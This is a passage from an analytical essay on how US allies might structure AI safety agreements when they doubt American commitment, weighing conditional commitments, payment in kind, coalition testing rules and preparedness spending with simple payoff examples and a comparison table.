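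Proposals for AI agreements include both rewards and exclusion. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests sharing AI resources to attract states that are not at the forefront. It also describes a plan in which states that meet safety standards would restrict their trade in AI products with states that don't. Under the "Secure Chips Agreement" in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), members could export large numbers of the most advanced chips only to states that complied with international safeguards. The best AI chips are mostly American designs, so this rule would probably put more pressure on the allies than on the United States.

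An ally that doubts the leader needs less confidence to contribute if the leader can't take the payment back. In the joint delay, a payment worth 2 that the ally keeps in any case works like the earlier private benefit of 2, so the ally needs only about 47% confidence. If the payment stops when the leader breaks its promise, the ally needs about 53%. Access to a model is the second kind of payment, because Washington or the developer can end it within days. Chips that have arrived and engineers who have learned a technique stay in the country. The leader may doubt the ally too, so it will prefer to pay with access, which can be withdrawn.

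The technology the leader shares could also make the race more dangerous by helping the ally build more capable models. This risk would be small if the bargain gave British testers early access, and greater if it gave France American training methods.

### A coalition without the leader

Allies can do some of the shared safety work without the United States. They can pool their testers and examine any model on sale in their countries. They can also require incident reports from every company that does business there and share the reports with one another. Each ally can use what it learns to patch its own systems, whatever the United States does.

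They could also require a safety test before a model is sold in their markets. Suppose a developer earns 30 a month from a new model, 6 of it from the coalition's countries, and the test takes two months. The developer can launch elsewhere first and lose only 12, so it will probably accept the test. But Americans will have been using the model for two months by the time the results arrive. If the testers find a flaw that costs 50 to repair, the developer needs more than eight months of coalition sales to recover the money. It may have replaced the model by then, so it might prefer to give up those sales.

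A rule in one market can have effects outside it when developers struggle to tell their customers apart, as Anthropic did in June. But with more time, a company could presumably build a system to distinguish them.

A coalition still can't impose restraint inside American laboratories. A market rule doesn't cover a model that a company is training or uses only internally, such as the unreleased one involved in the Hugging Face incident. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* treats American and Chinese participation as essential to stopping premature development of superintelligence.

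The members may also doubt one another. If Washington offers one of them early access to its models in return for dropping the test, the others can't be sure it will refuse. The members could agree that the rule takes effect only when countries with, say, four-fifths of the coalition's market have adopted it. No country would then have to be the only one to lose access to new models, although one that left later could still do better than those that stayed.

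### Measures that pay off even if the leader fails

The simplest arrangement is for the ally to choose work whose value doesn't depend on the leader. Finke uses "preparedness" to mean both safety research and society's ability to withstand the effects of AI, such as cyberattacks and sudden unemployment. An ally can repair its hospitals' software or write emergency plans no matter who is the American president.

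But this work may crowd out shared measures. Suppose an ally has 4 to spend. It can guard its model weights, which is worth 10*p* on average, or repair its hospitals' software, which is worth 6 whatever the leader does. It will choose the hospitals whenever *p* is below 0.6, even though guarding the weights would be worth the money whenever *p* is above 0.4. The ally's own citizens are better off, but a thief who steals the weights can use them against people in other countries.

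Safety research is appealing because its results remain useful after a president breaks a promise, but how much it protects people may depend on whether the leader also slows down. In one of Gan's simulations, two countries race at full speed until both have finished, and the probability of catastrophe is 99%. If the follower adopts half of the leader's safety discoveries, the probability falls only to 94%. If the leader slows down and does more safety research, the same sharing lowers the probability from 90% to 35%. A full-speed race in this scenario is so dangerous that hardly anything helps, so the contrast would probably be smaller if the risk were lower.

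Testing models can help an ally as well as other countries, so the ally has a good reason to keep its testers even when it has little faith in Washington's commitment.

### Matching the arrangement to the doubt

The six arrangements help with different doubts about the leader.

| Arrangement | The leader may not want to act | A successor or company may break the promise | The leader may cheat in secret |
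|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional commitment | Strong, since the ally pays nothing until the leader acts | Weak once the ally has started, unless it proceeds in steps | Weak, unless somebody can confirm that the leader has acted |
| Monitoring and penalties | Useful only if allies can afford to punish | Useful if the penalty also falls on the successor or company | Strong for large data centres, weak for research |
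| Exit rules | Little help | A warning, if the successor follows the rules | No help |
| Payment in kind | Some help if the leader needs the ally's restraint | Better for chips and knowledge than for access | Little help |
| Coalition without the leader | Useful for tests, reports and market rules | Useful for the same work | Can test models on sale, but not internal ones |
| Measures that pay off anyway | The ally keeps its own benefit | The ally keeps its own benefit | The ally keeps its own benefit |

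Some combinations of arrangements work better than any single one. A conditional commitment needs monitoring to show whether the leader has acted, and an exit rule gives the ally time to fall back on its own preparations.

### Does insurance make failure easier?

Several of these arrangements protect the ally against the leader's failure, but an American government may find it easier to leave when its allies have prepared for its departure. Suppose joint testing gives the leader a benefit of 4, and doing its share of the work takes away 3. It gains 1 by staying and nothing by leaving, so it stays. If the allies build a testing system that would give everyone half the benefit without the leader's help, the leader would gain 2 by leaving and only 1 by staying, which gives it a reason to leave.

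The allies can reply that this happens only when the leader also benefits from the insurance. If they had spent the money on repairing their own hospitals' software, the leader would still gain nothing by leaving. The allies' ability to manage without the leader can also make it more reliable. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader keeps sharing because the follower could start racing again, and a follower that had dismantled its programme would lack that leverage.

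Insurance can be worth having even if it makes failure somewhat more likely. In the joint delay, the ally gains 6 if the leader keeps its word and loses 9 if it doesn't. With a 30% chance of failure, the ally's expected gain is 1.5. If insurance cuts the loss to 6, then, ignoring its cost, the ally does better with it as long as the chance of failure stays below 37.5%. Nobody knows how much an ally's preparations affect American decisions. The interruptions in 2026 had mostly domestic causes, which suggests the effect is small.

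The objection still has some merit, because an ally's preparations give the leader the least reason to leave when they help only the ally. If Britain publishes its tests and safety research, the whole world benefits, including an American government that has stopped paying for its own.
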